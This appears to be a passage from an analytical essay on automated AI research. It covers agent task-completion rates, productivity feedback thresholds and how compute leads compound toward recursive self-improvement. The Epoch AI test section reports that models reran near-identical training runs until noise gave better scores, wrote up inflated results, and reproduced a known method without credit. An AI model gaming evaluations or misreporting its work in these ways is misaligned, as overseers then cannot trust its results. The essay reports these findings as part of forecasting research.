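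Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This shows at least that Anthropic thinks its rivals lack some of its knowledge and could use it quickly.

According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. But finding no bottleneck at a twofold speed-up is only weak evidence that there would be none at a tenfold one, since experiments would become a bottleneck only once AI labor is abundant.

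OpenAI has published more about how its researchers work than about how fast its models improve. In mid-August, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. By October the figure was 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's follow-up report from November. OpenAI estimated how often agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them without any human help:

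| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the increase may come from researchers getting better at choosing suitable tasks, rather than from better agents. Success also depends on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs, but agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

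In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, so the answer is only a rough measure of the agents' value. Interviewees still complained about the agents' research judgment. They credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

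These figures show that OpenAI has a new research input that depends on compute. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, which a developer short of chips would struggle to match for its whole staff. The figures don't show how much sooner OpenAI finds new methods, or whether its rivals get less from their own agents. OpenAI's September report lists compute as another limit on progress, one that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. It also found that researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI's compute had grown too, which may explain some of the increase.

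Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements may describe different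 periods, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely.

If automation had doubled Anthropic's pace and left Google DeepMind's unchanged, Anthropic should be gaining on Google by every broad measure of capability. Researchers could check this by applying the same analysis to both companies' scores on a single index. They can't use the companies' own figures, because each measures something different.

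### Tests of discovery and copying

A more direct test is to ask an AI system for a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Epoch AI gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access, and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

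Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but 15% after correcting for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced better scores, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. A human would have had to check everything, which reduces the value of the models' labor.

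Epoch AI then tested copying, though it didn't use that term. Some newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, which helped, but they still failed to match its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. This suggests that AI agents working alone had not yet raised δ in the gap equation very much, even for published methods.

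One technique and a handful of models can't support a general conclusion, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found a similar pattern in two case studies. The agents could do the engineering but had trouble with other parts of research, such as abandoning approaches that weren't working and judging what was worth publishing. If that is still true, the leader's human researchers remain a scarce input, and neither developer can make discoveries with chips alone.

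This may not be true for long. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A follower's agents could also become good at reproducing methods before a leader's agents become good at inventing them. Repeating the SDPO test on each new model, with and without the paper, would show which ability is improving faster. The difference between the two scores would be more useful for forecasting leads than either score alone.

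### Feedback below the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves research enough for progress to keep accelerating with a constant supply of human labor and compute. Their condition is

r × x × 6.5 > 1.

Here x is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If r is 1, x has to exceed about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so the newer model would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

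They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineering does not speed up all of research. But an average over 16 points may understate the latest gains, since each point seems to bring a larger gain than the last.

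The threshold is just as uncertain. The newer estimate of tenfold yearly efficiency gains implies an r of about 2.1, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may also be growing faster, which would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

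The comparison of 9% with 15% is about speed, but the same numbers have a consequence for leads. Let m be the percentage increase in research effort from a 1% increase in efficiency. It equals 6.5x, or about 0.56 if x is 9%. The research input is then A^m R, and the long-run efficiency ratio for private methods becomes

c^(r/(1−mr)).

If r is 1 and the leader has ten times the follower's compute, the ratio is 10 without feedback and nearly 200 at m = 0.56. If the engineers' real gain was twofold instead of fourfold, m is 0.28 and the ratio is about 25. So feedback too weak to sustain an acceleration could still make a compute advantage much more valuable, provided that only the leader can run its AI researchers. If the follower can run the same models, the ratio falls back to 10.
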